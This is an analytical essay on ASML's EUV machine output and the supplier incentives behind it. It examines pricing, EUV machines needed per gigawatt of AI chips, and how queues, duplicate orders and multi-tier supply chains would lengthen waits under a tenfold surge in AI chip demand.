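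ASML sold 44 low-NA machines in 2025, just under half of the 90 a year it had planned to be able to make. Weak demand could explain that gap, but demand was strong by 2026, and ASML still expected to ship only about 65 that year. Capacity for 90 would have been very useful by then, so at least one essential part of it probably wasn't ready.

In *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, SemiAnalysis doubted from the start that ASML could ship that many machines and that customers would want them. The doubt about demand looks justified for 2025, and the one about supply looks justified for 2026.

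ASML had the money to expand. Wennink estimated the extra investment at about €0.5 billion a year for five years and expected the supply chain to invest about €2 billion in total, for a combined total of roughly €4.5 billion. The day before his presentation, ASML announced that it would buy back up to €12 billion of its own shares by the end of 2025. A company short of cash would be unlikely to plan a buyback of that size, but the buyback doesn't show whether more spending would have added capacity sooner.

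Spare capacity also looks cheap for ASML itself. Wennink estimated that the expansion would add about €0.2 billion a year in depreciation, the accounting cost of buildings and equipment as they age. At ASML's usual margins, that is less than the gross profit on two EUV machines. Idle staff and unsold parts would add to the cost, but a company that expected even a moderate chance of another boom would have had good reason to build early.

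ASML's suppliers had less to gain from expanding. A hypothetical supplier that sells one €1 million part for each machine and keeps 20% as profit would earn €6 million from thirty extra machines a year, compared with nearly €4 billion in gross profit for ASML. If the supplier needed a €20 million plant to make those thirty parts, it would have to sell them for more than three years to recover its money. It might well refuse a risk that would be trivial for ASML, and its refusal alone would be enough to delay all thirty machines.

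Few suppliers publicly discuss what they concluded from 2022, so their views have to be inferred. A supplier that had prepared for 90 machines would have used about half of its capacity in 2025 and, at ASML's planned output, 72% in 2026 and about 94% in 2027. Its investment would eventually have proved useful, but only after an expensive period of underuse. A supplier that held back avoided that expense and could reasonably feel that it had been right to discount ASML's target. Wennink had also promised flexibility to "adjust in down-cycle" in his presentation, so suppliers knew that the plan could shrink.

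That experience probably makes suppliers slower to believe the next target. In October 2026, ASML was investigating another expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Customers keep raising their forecasts (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Suppliers heard similar promises four years earlier, but firm orders for 2027 and 2028 now support part of the demand.

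### Why price does not clear the queue

A seller with too many customers can avoid a queue by raising its price until enough of them drop out. ASML does this only to a limited extent. It has long based the price of a new EUV model mainly on how many wafers it prints per hour, not on how scarce the machine is. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (2026) quotes ASML's finance chief, Dassen, as saying that customers had until then received improvements such as more accurate alignment "for free".

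ASML now wants payment for those improvements too. According to a report by The Information, relayed in TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Seeks Higher Tool Prices as TSMC Pushes Back* (2026), it also plans to raise DUV prices by 10%, and TSMC, its largest customer, is said to be resisting. Hsiao (2026) writes in *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash* that raising prices is something ASML "rarely does".

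Even if ASML succeeds in raising prices, the increase will not affect machines already on order, because their prices are set, subject to adjustment for inflation. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*, meaningful increases for low-NA machines should therefore apply mainly to deliveries from late 2028.

A 10% rise would also deter few buyers, because a chipmaker that can sell every chip it makes will pay far more than 10% extra for a machine. If customers drop 1% of their orders for every 5% added to the price, a 10% rise would cut orders by only 2%. At that rate, ASML would have to raise prices by 50%, or about €120 million on an average EUV machine, to cut orders by 10%.

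ASML has good reasons to avoid a price increase on that scale. Only a handful of companies buy EUV machines, and ASML will need their business for decades. TSMC can't buy EUV machines elsewhere, but it can delay buying ASML's newest products. It has already put off buying the high-NA machine, which costs around $400 million, and has indicated that it is unlikely to use it even for a manufacturing process planned for about 2029. That strategy relies on cheaper low-NA machines, which helps explain why TSMC would object to paying more for them.

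The two companies also depend on each other's engineering. In September 2026, less than two months after the reports of a dispute, ASML and TSMC announced an initiative to develop larger masks for high-NA lithography (ASML, 2026). They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and a lithography system that is ready for advanced production by 2033. A customer that felt exploited during a shortage would be a difficult partner for such a long project.

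Chipmakers compete largely for places in the queue, and a newcomer may wait years even if it needs the equipment more urgently and would pay more. Suppliers also learn less about how much customers value speed, and earn less from it. If chipmakers bid openly for early delivery, ASML would learn how much they would pay to get a machine a month earlier, and could use the extra income to pay parts makers to expand sooner.

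### Is scarcity profitable?

Another possible explanation is market power. A monopolist can earn more by selling fewer machines at a higher price, so ASML might be limiting output deliberately. Whether this would be profitable depends on how much extra output would lower its prices.

Suppose ASML sells 85 machines a year at €240 million each and makes a gross profit of €130 million on each one. Selling ten more at the same price would add €1.3 billion to gross profit. But if the larger supply forced ASML to cut the price of all 95 machines by 6%, gross profit would fall by almost €1.4 billion, which is more than the extra machines would have added.

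ASML's order book is full, so it probably would not have to cut prices to sell more machines. The next ten would go to customers who are already waiting, at prices close to those in existing contracts, so ASML would keep nearly all of the €1.3 billion. The queue is also evidence that ASML is not deliberately restricting output, because a monopolist that did so to raise its profits would normally charge enough to eliminate the queue. ASML has instead forgone a great deal of money by charging less.

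Scarcity could still help ASML in less direct ways. Shortages strengthen its position when it negotiates future prices, and Dassen acknowledged having more room to raise them. EUV machines also stay in use for many years, so a burst of deliveries now could leave chipmakers with more than they need and reduce later orders. A monopolist may prefer steady growth to a boom and a slump, which from outside looks much like ordinary fear of overbuilding. An offer to buy every machine from a new plant for ten years would help show which motive a supplier has, because one that feared a slump should accept, while one that wanted to keep its product scarce might not.

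ASML's recent plans don't look like an attempt to keep machines scarce. Low-NA output would rise from 44 machines in 2025 to about 110 in 2028, though the final increase was still under study in July 2026. ASML's profits are a poor test of whether it was exploiting the shortage. Its gross margin rose from 54.0% in the second quarter of 2026 to 57.5% in the third, but some of that increase may have come from upgrades to machines already in fabs, which trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reports had done surprisingly well.

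Market power probably affects when suppliers expand more than how much they eventually sell. In the example of the €100 million plant, waiting a year cost the supplier only €20 million of its later profits, because most customers waited too. If a rival could have taken enough of them to raise that loss to €58 million, the supplier would have done as well by building at once. Zeiss has no such rival in EUV optics, and many makers of specialised parts have none either, so their customers have to wait.

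## What a tenfold expansion would ask of toolmakers

A supplier deciding whether to build a plant has to estimate how many machines its customers will want. "Ten times as many chips" doesn't determine that number. Toolmakers might have to deliver no extra machines, or nine times as many as fabs now own, depending on what grows tenfold.

### Four meanings of tenfold

Suppose an industry has 100 machines of one kind, with 25 used to make AI chips and 75 used to make chips for phones, computers and other products. The toolmaker delivers 15 new machines a year.

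Chipmakers could make more AI chips without new machines by taking wafers from other products. But going from 25 machines to all 100 would only quadruple AI chip output. A tenfold rise would take 250 machines, so the industry would be 150 short even if it made no other chips. Reallocation alone can raise AI chip output tenfold only if AI starts with a tenth of capacity or less.

Ten times the computing power is an easier goal than ten times the wafers, because chips improve. If a wafer of new chips does 2.5 times as much computing as a wafer of old ones, AI needs only four times the wafers, or 100 machines, up from 25.

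Expanding wafer capacity tenfold across all products would raise the number of machines needed from 100 to 1,000. Even if the toolmaker also increased its output tenfold, from 15 machines a year to 150, it would need six years to deliver the additional 900.

| What grows tenfold | New machines in this example |
|---|---|
| AI chips, using only wafers from other products | None, but output stops at four times |
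| AI computing power, with chips 2.5 times better per wafer | 75 if other products keep their machines, none if they give them all up |
| Wafer capacity | 900 |
| Yearly output of machines | 135 more each year |

The factor of 2.5 is invented, and the real gain depends heavily on the measure. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel* (2026), a March interview with the founder of SemiAnalysis, contains two different figures for chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The host compared operations in the same number format and found the B100 about three times as fast as the older A100. Patel answered that on two Chinese AI models, Nvidia's Blackwell generation was about 20 times as fast as the previous one, Hopper, although TSMC makes both with the same generation of manufacturing technology. Both gains are smaller per wafer because the newer chips combine two pieces of silicon. A forecaster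 who expects another gain like Patel's could predict most or all of a tenfold increase in computing without any new machines.

### Stock and flow

Wafer capacity depends on the number of machines installed, and toolmakers deliver only a fraction of that number each year. In the example, they normally deliver 15 machines a year to an industry that has 100. Expanding tenfold in three years would take 900 more machines, or an average of 300 a year, which is twenty times normal deliveries. Over ten years, the average would be 90 a year, or six times normal. Neither figure includes replacements for machines that wear out.

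These averages understate the output toolmakers would eventually have to reach, since none can jump to twenty times its current output on the first day. If output grows by the same percentage every year, output in the last year has to be far above the average.

| Time to reach ten times the stock | Average deliveries a year | Growth needed each year | Deliveries in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
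| 3 years | 300 (20 times normal) | 253% | 660 (44 times normal) |
| 5 years | 180 (12 times normal) | 98% | 460 (31 times normal) |
| 10 years | 90 (6 times normal) | 31% | 230 (15 times normal) |

Demand drops once the expansion ends. If fabs go back to buying machines equal to 15% of their stock each year, they will buy 150 a year, 77% fewer than in the last year of the three-year expansion. If they stop growing and only replace machines after twenty years of use, they will buy 50 a year, a fall of 92%. After the ten-year expansion, the corresponding falls are 35% and 78%.

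In the three-year case, the toolmaker delivers 53 machines in the first year, 187 in the second and 660 in the third. A parts supplier can work out before building anything that most of the capacity it adds for the third year would be busy for that year only. Few suppliers would build such a plant without a customer's guarantee, even if they were certain the boom was real. The slower expansion is much easier to finance because each plant has more years to earn back its cost.

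The time a supplier needs to reach ten times its output follows from its growth rate *g*:

years = ln 10 / ln(1 + *g*)

| Yearly growth in output | Years to reach ten times the output |
|---|---|
| 15% | 16.5 |
| 30% | 8.8 |
| 50% | 5.7 |
| 100% | 3.3 |

### The same sums for EUV machines

Patel estimated that fabs already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML sold 48 in 2025, about 17% of the midpoint, so the example's 15% is close to the real ratio. In July, ASML (2026) outlined an expansion that would raise low-NA output from about 65 machines in 2026 to 85 in 2027 and perhaps 110 in 2028.

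Expanding the stock tenfold, from 275 machines to 2,750, would require ASML to add 2,475. Doing so over three years would mean 825 a year, about 17 times its 2025 sales and 13 times its 2026 plan. Over ten years, it would mean about 250 a year, roughly four times the 2026 plan.

If ASML kept raising output by 30% a year from 65 machines a year, it would pass 650 a year in 2035, and the installed stock would reach 2,750, ten times its early-2026 size, in the same year. If ASML doubled output every year instead, it would pass 650 machines a year in 2030, and the stock would reach 2,750 early in 2031. ASML has committed to only one year of 30% growth so far, and nine in a row would be extraordinary for a machine this complex.

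Newer machines print faster, so a fab needs fewer of them. In July 2025, ASML (2025) said that its most advanced customers would add about 30% more EUV capacity that year than in 2024, with about the same number of machines. It sold 44 low-NA machines in 2025, up from 42 in 2024. The next model, due in small numbers in 2027, will print 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

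If each new machine did the work of 1.3 existing ones, a tenfold expansion in capacity would take about 1,900 new machines instead of 2,475. At 30% growth a year, ASML would reach that total in 2034, only about a year sooner, because much of the total comes from the last few years of the ramp.

EUV machines can't make chips without the rest of the production line. A wafer on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is used for Nvidia's newest chips, has about 70 patterned layers, and EUV machines print only about 20 of them. DUV machines print the others, and their shipments are on a flatter trend than those of EUV machines. ASML expects to ship around 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, about as many as in 2025, and Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts its plans at 170 in 2027 and 220 in 2028.

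### EUV machines per gigawatt of AI chips

AI companies usually state their plans in gigawatts, the electrical power that their data centres draw. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel converted gigawatts into EUV machines. He estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin, the Nvidia generation due in late 2026, takes:

- 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometre process
- 6,000 wafers on the older 5-nanometre process
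- 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the main type of working memory

At 20 EUV layers each, the 3-nanometre wafers go through EUV machines 1.1 million times. Patel rounded the total for all three kinds to 2 million passes, which leaves an average of about five for each of the other wafers. He assumed that a machine prints 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000 passes a year

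2,000,000 / 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

Patel estimated that printing a gigawatt of chips in a year takes about three and a half lithography machines. He said those machines together cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data centre costs around $50 billion. The same machines can print another gigawatt of chips the next year.

Patel expected ASML to make about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. That would bring the total number of machines to about 700. If all of them worked on AI chips, which he did not expect, they could print enough chips for 200 gigawatts a year. He compared this with the AI companies' goals. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants 52 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade, and Patel thought Anthropic and Google would need about the same. Elon Musk wants 100. Together that is 256 gigawatts a year, which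 would require about 900 machines.

The speed of 75 wafers an hour is the weakest number in the calculation. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, SemiWiki forum user nl pointed out that ASML specifies 165 to 220 wafers an hour for recent models, and suggested that the ceiling might therefore be 400 to 500 gigawatts.

ASML's specification assumes a low dose, which is the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of resist. A participant in another SemiWiki thread argued that a realistic dose is twice as high. Doubling the dose doubles the exposure time, but the machine also spends time moving wafers, so its speed falls by less than half. At the higher dose, a machine specified at 220 wafers an hour should still process at least 110, and one specified at 165 should process at least 83. Patel's figure of 75 looks reasonable for older machines with some idle time but too low for new ones.

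At 110 wafers an hour, it takes 2.3 machines to print the chips for one gigawatt a year, so 700 machines could print enough for about 300 gigawatts a year. That seems a more plausible upper limit than 400 to 500, which would require fabs to match ASML's specified speeds at the low dose. Patel said he was ignoring improvements in speed to keep things simple.

His forecast of ASML's output can now be compared with later guidance. The April figures come from a Reuters story that Nenni (2026) posted on SemiWiki as *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI chip demand boosts new orders*.

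| Year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML, April 2026 | ASML, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 70 | 60 | About 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | No figure | No figure | About 110, under study |
| 2030 | A little over 100 | No figure | No figure |

ASML's figures cover only low-NA machines, and Patel did not say whether his include high-NA ones. His figures were close for 2026 and 2027 but are probably too low after that, since ASML may reach his 2030 figure two years early. ASML is also looking for ways to expand further and began building a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

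If ASML's output reaches 110 machines a year in 2028 and stays there, fabs will have about 755 machines by the end of 2030, enough for 216 gigawatts a year at Patel's rate. If output keeps growing by 30% a year, they will have about 860 machines, enough for 247 gigawatts a year. The machines delivered in 2030 would contribute little until 2031. ASML's higher plans raise Patel's ceiling by 8% to 23%, much less than a different assumption about speed would change it.

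Patel's ceiling is also based on what he expected suppliers to do, and they may do more. He said that neither ASML nor Zeiss had tried to expand massively, because they did not foresee demand on the scale that AI companies do. He predicted that ASML would become the main constraint on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. ASML's October warning of a shortfall in 2027 and 2028 supports the direction of that forecast, but even with a shortage of EUV machines, another limit could be tighter, such as the two to three years that Patel said a new fab takes to build.

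### How much capacity AI could take from other products

Chipmakers don't usually report how much of their advanced wafer output goes into AI chips, so the share for 2026 has to be estimated. Patel said data centres in the United States would add roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity that year. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making the chips for that capacity would take 70 EUV machines, or 23% to 28% of those installed.

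The estimate is rough. It leaves out data centres in other countries, and including them would raise the share. It also assumes every chip is a Rubin, although most chips going into data centres in 2026 are older designs that need a different mix of wafers. If machines print faster than Patel assumed, AI occupies fewer of them. Taken at face value, a share of about a quarter means that AI chip output could roughly quadruple if all the wafers used for other products went to AI chips instead.

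There is much less room to expand on the particular process that AI chips use. The host cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia will have more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers by 2027. Nvidia will use some of those for processors and networking chips, but Google's and Amazon's AI chips will take part of the remaining 30%. If all of Nvidia's wafers went into AI chips and nobody else's did, taking over the whole process would raise AI chip output by only about 40%.

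Both estimates can be right because they cover different capacity. The EUV estimate includes machines in memory fabs, at Intel and Samsung, and on TSMC's other processes. A chipmaker can't easily turn a memory line into a line for AI processors, and Nvidia can't quickly move a chip designed for one process to another.

Patel thought the easy part of reallocation was over. Phones and PCs used to take most of the industry's output, but Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix. He said that when Google asked TSMC for many more wafers in late 2025, TSMC offered perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. He also said TSMC would rather give Amazon wafers for ordinary processors than for AI chips, because it expects demand for ordinary processors to be steadier. A chipmaker that worries about a bust has reason to keep its other customers even when AI companies would buy all its output.

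The host suggested also making AI chips in older fabs, using the 7-nanometre process, which can work without EUV. He guessed roughly that the 3-nanometre and 7-nanometre processes could each supply 150,000 wafers a month, with each older wafer worth half as much, and thought this might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. But on Patel's wafer counts, 1.8 million older wafers a year would match only about 16 gigawatts of Rubin chips. Patel expected even less, because spreading the work over more, weaker chips means moving more data between them, which is slow. Those chips would still need memory.

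### Ten times the AI chips, with other products left alone

If making AI chips took 70 EUV machines in 2026, making ten times as many AI chips would take 700. The other 205 machines could keep making other chips, so fabs would need 630 more in total. That is about a quarter of the additional machines needed to expand all wafer capacity tenfold, because AI chips would have started with only about a quarter of the machines.

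The dates below assume that ASML meets its plans for 2027 and 2028, then keeps raising output by 30% a year, and that all the extra capacity goes to AI.

| What grows tenfold | New EUV machines | When ASML would have delivered them |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, with chips 2.5 times better per wafer | 210 | 2028 |
| AI chips | 630 | 2031 |
| Wafer capacity for all products | 2,475 | 2035 |

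If ASML's output stayed at 110 machines a year after 2028, AI chip production could not grow tenfold until 2032. A larger starting share for AI would also delay this slightly. If AI already occupied 40% of EUV machines, fabs would need 990 more, and at 30% growth ASML would deliver the last of them around the middle of 2032. Fabs would then need some months to install the machines and start production.

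## How a surge of orders lengthens the wait

The dates above assume that ASML's expansion goes smoothly however many orders arrive. People who expect disproportionate delays think the surge itself would cause trouble. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that the long lead times of 2022 "would be even longer if demand was higher", which is hard to dispute. The bolder claim is that ten times the orders would mean more than ten times the wait. It rests on four premises:

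1. Orders can rise much faster than output.
2. Orders that toolmakers can't fill join a queue, and later buyers wait behind them.
3. A longer queue makes buyers order earlier, or order more than they need, which lengthens the queue again.
4. Each tier of suppliers has to expand before the tier it supplies can produce more.

All four hold under some conditions. Whether the wait then grows more than proportionally depends mostly on how long it was to begin with and how soon suppliers start to expand.

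### How fast orders can jump

ASML's record orders in the last quarter of 2025 were about 2.7 times the average of the previous three quarters, but its machine sales rose by only 36% from the third quarter to the fourth.

Orders for machines also jump further than demand for the goods the machines make. Anderson, Fine and colleagues (1995), in *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain*, explain this with a manufacturer that replaces 10% of its machines each year. If its sales rise by 5% and stay there, it needs 5% more machines as well as the usual replacements, so it orders 15 machines for every 100 it owns instead of 10. A 5% rise in sales therefore raises orders by 50%. The jump is larger for machines that last longer. If the manufacturer replaced only 5% a year, the same rise in sales would double its orders.

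Their data on American machine tools, which cut or form metal, show swings of this kind. Between 1974 and 1992, orders and shipments sometimes changed by more than 50% in a year, while GDP usually changed by 2% or 3%. The jump in the example is also temporary, because the manufacturer's orders fall back to a little over 10 a year once it has its extra machines.

A tenfold jump in orders seems much less likely than a threefold one, because chipmakers need money for the machines and somewhere to put them. Ten years of output at ASML's 2026 rate would be 650 low-NA EUV machines. At the average 2025 price, they would cost about €156 billion, more than six times ASML's machine sales that year, and chipmakers would still have to buy the rest of the production line. A fab takes two or three years to build, so even if the order book filled very quickly, many of the orders would be for delivery several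 years later.

### The arithmetic of the queue

Suppose customers order ten years' worth of a toolmaker's current output on a single day, all for delivery as soon as possible. If output stays the same, the last machine arrives ten years later.

Now suppose output grows continuously by 30% a year from the day of the orders. Measured in years of current output, the toolmaker is producing at a rate of 1.3ᵗ after *t* years. Its total deliveries by time *T* are the area under that curve:

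deliveries by time *T* = ∫₀ᵀ 1.3ᵗ dt = (1.3ᵀ − 1) / ln 1.3

The last machine arrives when this total reaches 10:

1.3ᵀ = 1 + 10 × ln 1.3 ≈ 3.62

*T* = ln 3.62 / ln 1.3 ≈ 4.9 years

The toolmaker delivers about 1.1 times its current annual output in the first year, 1.5 times in the second, 1.9 times in the third and 2.5 times in the fourth. It fills the last orders late in the fifth year. Half of the customers have their machines after 3.2 years.

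Growth in output also makes delivery time rise more slowly than the size of the order. Expanding the stock of EUV machines tenfold would take 2,475 more machines, or about 38 years of output at the 2026 pace. If output grew 30% a year, ASML would need 9.1 years to deliver them. This order is 3.8 times as large as the one in the example but takes less than twice as long to deliver.

Output usually starts growing some time after the orders arrive. In 2022, ASML's suppliers needed about two years before they could support many more machines. If output stayed flat for two years and then grew by 30% a year, delivering the ten years' worth of machines would take 6.3 years.

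The proportional increase in the wait depends on both these totals and the wait before the surge. Suppose a toolmaker needs six months to build a machine and normally receives exactly as many orders as it can fill. For one year, orders run at ten times that rate, then return to normal. The table gives the wait for a buyer who signs at the end of that year. In the second row, the toolmaker already had an eighteen-month queue before the surge, so its lead time was two years.

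| Lead time before the surge | If output stays constant | If output grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.5 years (19 times as long) | 4.4 years (8.8 times) |
| 2 years | 11 years (5.5 times) | 4.8 years (2.4 times) |

The claim that waits would grow more than tenfold is true in only one of the four cases, where the wait starts short and the toolmaker never expands. A short starting wait makes any later delay look larger as a multiple, but the buyer in the second row waits longer in absolute terms.

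If the tenfold orders lasted for two years, the two-year wait would grow to 20 years at constant output, or to 5.7 years with 30% growth. But chipmakers would have little use for equipment that arrives in 20 years, and many would give up long before the queue reached that length.

### Waits near full capacity

Waits can also climb steeply while orders are still below capacity. The standard queueing formula covers a single workstation where orders arrive at random and jobs vary in length:

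average time in the queue = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *s* is the average time per job and *u* is the share of capacity in use. The queue grows because a workstation can't save idle time for later. If no orders arrive for a month, that month's capacity is lost, and when three then arrive together, two have to wait. A busier workstation has less idle time to catch up.

When the workstation runs at 80% of capacity, the average order waits for four job lengths before work on it starts. If orders rise by 15%, the workstation runs at 92% and the average wait grows to 11.5 job lengths, almost three times as long, even when no parts are missing.

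The formula overstates the danger for a toolmaker with many assembly bays, because an order can go to whichever bay is free first. The next table assumes 22 weeks in the cleanroom, as ASML recently needed, and compares one bay with 28, the number ASML would need at that pace for its 2026 output. The figures for 28 bays come from a standard approximation.

| Share of capacity in use | Average queue, one bay | Average queue, 28 bays |
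|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88 weeks | 1 week |
| 90% | 198 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 95% | 418 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 99% | 2,178 weeks | 74 weeks |

These are long-run averages, and the longest would take decades to develop. Toolmakers also schedule production slots months ahead, which removes some of the randomness. If orders still arrived at random but every job took the same time, the queue for a single bay would be half as long.

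Small firms that make parts are therefore more exposed to a surge of orders than ASML. A firm with one coating machine or one measuring chamber is close to the single-bay case and needs a lot of spare capacity to deliver promptly. Spare capacity costs money, and *Understanding Supplier Production Systems*, a guide for managers of large capital projects, describes how suppliers trade it off against lead time and profit.

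Terwiesch and colleagues collected records that contain direct evidence of congestion among chip-equipment suppliers. When one order took unusually long, the next order to the same supplier tended to take longer too. The correlation was only about 0.17, so most of the variation between orders had other causes.

### Duplicate orders

A queue also changes how buyers behave. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) analyse the "bullwhip effect", in which orders vary more than final sales and the variation grows from tier to tier. They cite the common view that the DRAM market is much more volatile than the computer market. In a companion article, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, they describe how Procter & Gamble executives found that shops sold Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate while distributors' orders swung widely.

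One of the four causes they identify is the "rationing game", which buyers play when they expect a shortage. Suppose three chipmakers each need 40 machines, but the toolmaker can make only 60 this year and fills the same fraction of every order. If each chipmaker orders 40, each receives 20. If one orders 80 while the others order 40, it receives 30 and they receive 15 each. The others therefore have a reason to order 80 too, but if they do, each chipmaker receives 20 again.

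The chipmakers have gained nothing by inflating their orders, but the order book has grown from 120 machines to 240. Backlog cover has risen from two years to four, although the chipmakers need no more machines than before and the toolmaker's output hasn't changed.

Cohen and colleagues list cases from other industries. Customers of the phone maker Motorola over-ordered before Christmas 1994 because they feared a shortage. Computer makers suspected their distributors of placing "phantom orders", and often built only a fraction of what the distributors forecast.

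Over-ordering probably matters much less for EUV machines. ASML is the only seller, so buyers can't place the same order with two companies and cancel the slower one. They can still order more machines than they need, but most would pay a penalty for cancelling, and ASML has few EUV customers and knows a lot about their fabs. Orders for ordinary parts are easier to duplicate, since a toolmaker can order the same controller from several distributors.

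### The lead time syndrome

Quoted waits can lengthen even if every order reflects a real need. Hal Mather and George Plossl, who wrote on production planning in the 1970s, described a loop now called the lead time syndrome. When deliveries run late, planners allow more time for the next ones and so order earlier. The extra orders add to the supplier's workload, and deliveries take even longer.

Suppose chipmakers together need ten machines a month, and a toolmaker delivers ten a month and quotes a lead time of six months. Buyers place each order six months ahead, so the backlog is 60 machines. After a few late deliveries, the toolmaker raises its quote to twelve months. To keep their fabs on schedule, buyers now have to order at once for the following six months as well. They place 70 orders that month instead of ten, which raises the backlog to 120 machines. That is twelve months of output,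 so the new quote is now accurate, but only because buyers acted on it.

The loop also runs in reverse. If the toolmaker cuts its quoted lead time back to six months, buyers who have already ordered for the next year can stop ordering for six months. If they do, new orders fall to zero, although chipmakers still need ten machines a month. A supplier that watches only its order book could easily mistake the effects of a changing quote for a boom and then a slump in demand.

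According to reports from late 2026, chipmakers had begun talks over supply contracts one to two years earlier than usual. This fits this pattern, but it fits a real shortage equally well, and the two can occur together.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the loop does. *An explicit analysis of the lead time syndrome* models a factory that makes one product and keeps updating its planned lead time as its workload changes. The updates make ordering erratic, which makes workloads and production times even more variable. *Dynamic planned lead times in production planning and control systems* (Thurer, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) notes that many companies want to adjust their planned lead times as demand fluctuates, and questions whether the syndrome matters. Some adjustment is surely sensible, because a chipmaker that ignored a real increase in the wait would order its machines too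 late to have them when its fab opened.

### The quoted wait and real output

In the examples of the rationing game and the raised quote, the toolmaker delivers as many machines as before. Inflated and early orders lengthen the quoted wait but reduce real output only indirectly, so anyone who uses that wait to predict chip production will be too pessimistic.

A surge of orders can lengthen the wait by sending machines to the wrong buyers. The chipmaker that inflated its order most may receive machines before its building is ready, while another has a finished fab and no machines to install. Constant rescheduling can do similar damage inside a supplier's factory. IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* describes the Swiss defence supplier Oerlikon Contraves, where planners kept rescheduling open orders and updating lead times, but on-time delivery remained poor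 until the company began overhauling its planning.

The other is mistrust. Terwiesch and colleagues compare the cycle of inflated forecasts and late starts to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. In a surge, the same mistrust could delay new plants as well as individual machines.

Firm early orders can raise output too. A chipmaker that commits in 2026 to a machine for 2029 lengthens the quoted lead time to about three years, but it also gives ASML and its parts makers three years' notice, which can provide the assurance they need to expand.

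### When one tier waits for another

A toolmaker can't build more machines than its suppliers can supply parts for, and those suppliers need machinery and materials from their own suppliers. Suppose the toolmaker needs two years to expand, its parts makers three, and their suppliers four. If all of them start together, the expansion takes four years, which is how long the slowest tier needs. If each tier waits for the tier beneath it to finish, the expansion takes 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 years.

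Both cases involve the same construction work. The extra five years come entirely from waiting, so the reason each tier waits is very important.

Some of the reasons are physical. A mirror maker can't install polishing machines before it has a building, and can't polish mirrors until the machines are made. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that most of the work of expanding can go on in parallel, but that "chains of tools to build tools to build tools cannot be". Each tool must indeed exist before it can be used, but its maker can often build it while other work goes on. If a mirror plant takes four years and needs its polishing machines only for the last one, their maker can take three years to deliver them without delaying the plant.

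Other reasons are commercial. A parts maker could break ground at the same time as ASML but may prefer to wait for a firm order because caution is profitable. Waiting for an order usually takes less time than waiting for another company to finish its factory. If each tier in the example starts one year after the tier it supplies, the last one begins in year two and finishes in year six, two years later than if all the tiers had started together.

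Real companies fall somewhere between these extremes. In 2022, ASML asked all its suppliers at once to prepare for higher output, which is close to a simultaneous start, but its capacity plan for 90 EUV machines apparently still fell short. Toolmakers also often start a machine before they have a firm order, which is much less risky than building a plant. *The Customization-Responsiveness Squeeze*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes machine-tool builders doing the same.

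A larger surge also reaches more tiers of the supply chain. Suppose the toolmaker in the example has very little spare capacity, its parts makers can increase their output by 50%, and their suppliers can triple theirs.

| Rise in orders | Who has to expand | All start together | Each waits for the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Toolmaker | 2 years | 2 years |
| Double | Toolmaker and parts makers | 3 years | 5 years |
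| Tenfold | All three tiers | 4 years | 9 years |

This is a good reason to expect longer delays from a tenfold expansion than from the 30% increases toolmakers now plan. Even in the worst column, though, the delay is only four and a half times as long. The table assumes that a tier takes as long to expand tenfold as to expand by half, which is optimistic for anything that depends on skilled people.

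Orders grow from tier to tier much faster than delays do. For example, a mirror maker that has 100 polishing machines, replaces ten a year and wants 30% more machines within a year would order 40, four times the usual number. If the firm that builds these machines also replaced a tenth of its equipment each year and tried to quadruple its output at once, it would order 31 times as much equipment as usual. In practice it would work overtime and let a queue form, because the mirror maker's orders would fall back a year later.

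Firms far down the supply chain often serve many industries, so a surge in chipmaking orders affects them less. If chipmaking normally accounted for 2% of a machine builder's sales, a 31-fold rise in that business would increase its total orders by 60%, which would be difficult but manageable. The danger is with suppliers far down the chain that make something only the chip industry uses.

### Trained people

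Training is the part of an expansion most like a chain of tools to build tools, because experienced workers have to teach the new ones. The machine-tool study by Anderson and colleagues is mainly a computer simulation of this problem. In the simulation, a manufacturer orders machines from a supplier whose output depends on its workforce. New employees are half as productive as trained ones and take up trained employees' time. They normally need five years to learn the job, but can need up to ten if newcomers dominate the workforce.

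When the manufacturer's own orders rise by 8% and stay at that level, the supplier hires slowly, and its backlog begins to shrink only after about twenty months. The supplier eventually hires slightly too many people and has to cut some jobs. Repeated booms and slumps are worse because the supplier loses experienced people in each slump. When demand swings widely, the share of newcomers rises from 33% to 47%, and the supplier needs an average of 11.8 employees to do the work that 10 do when demand is steady.

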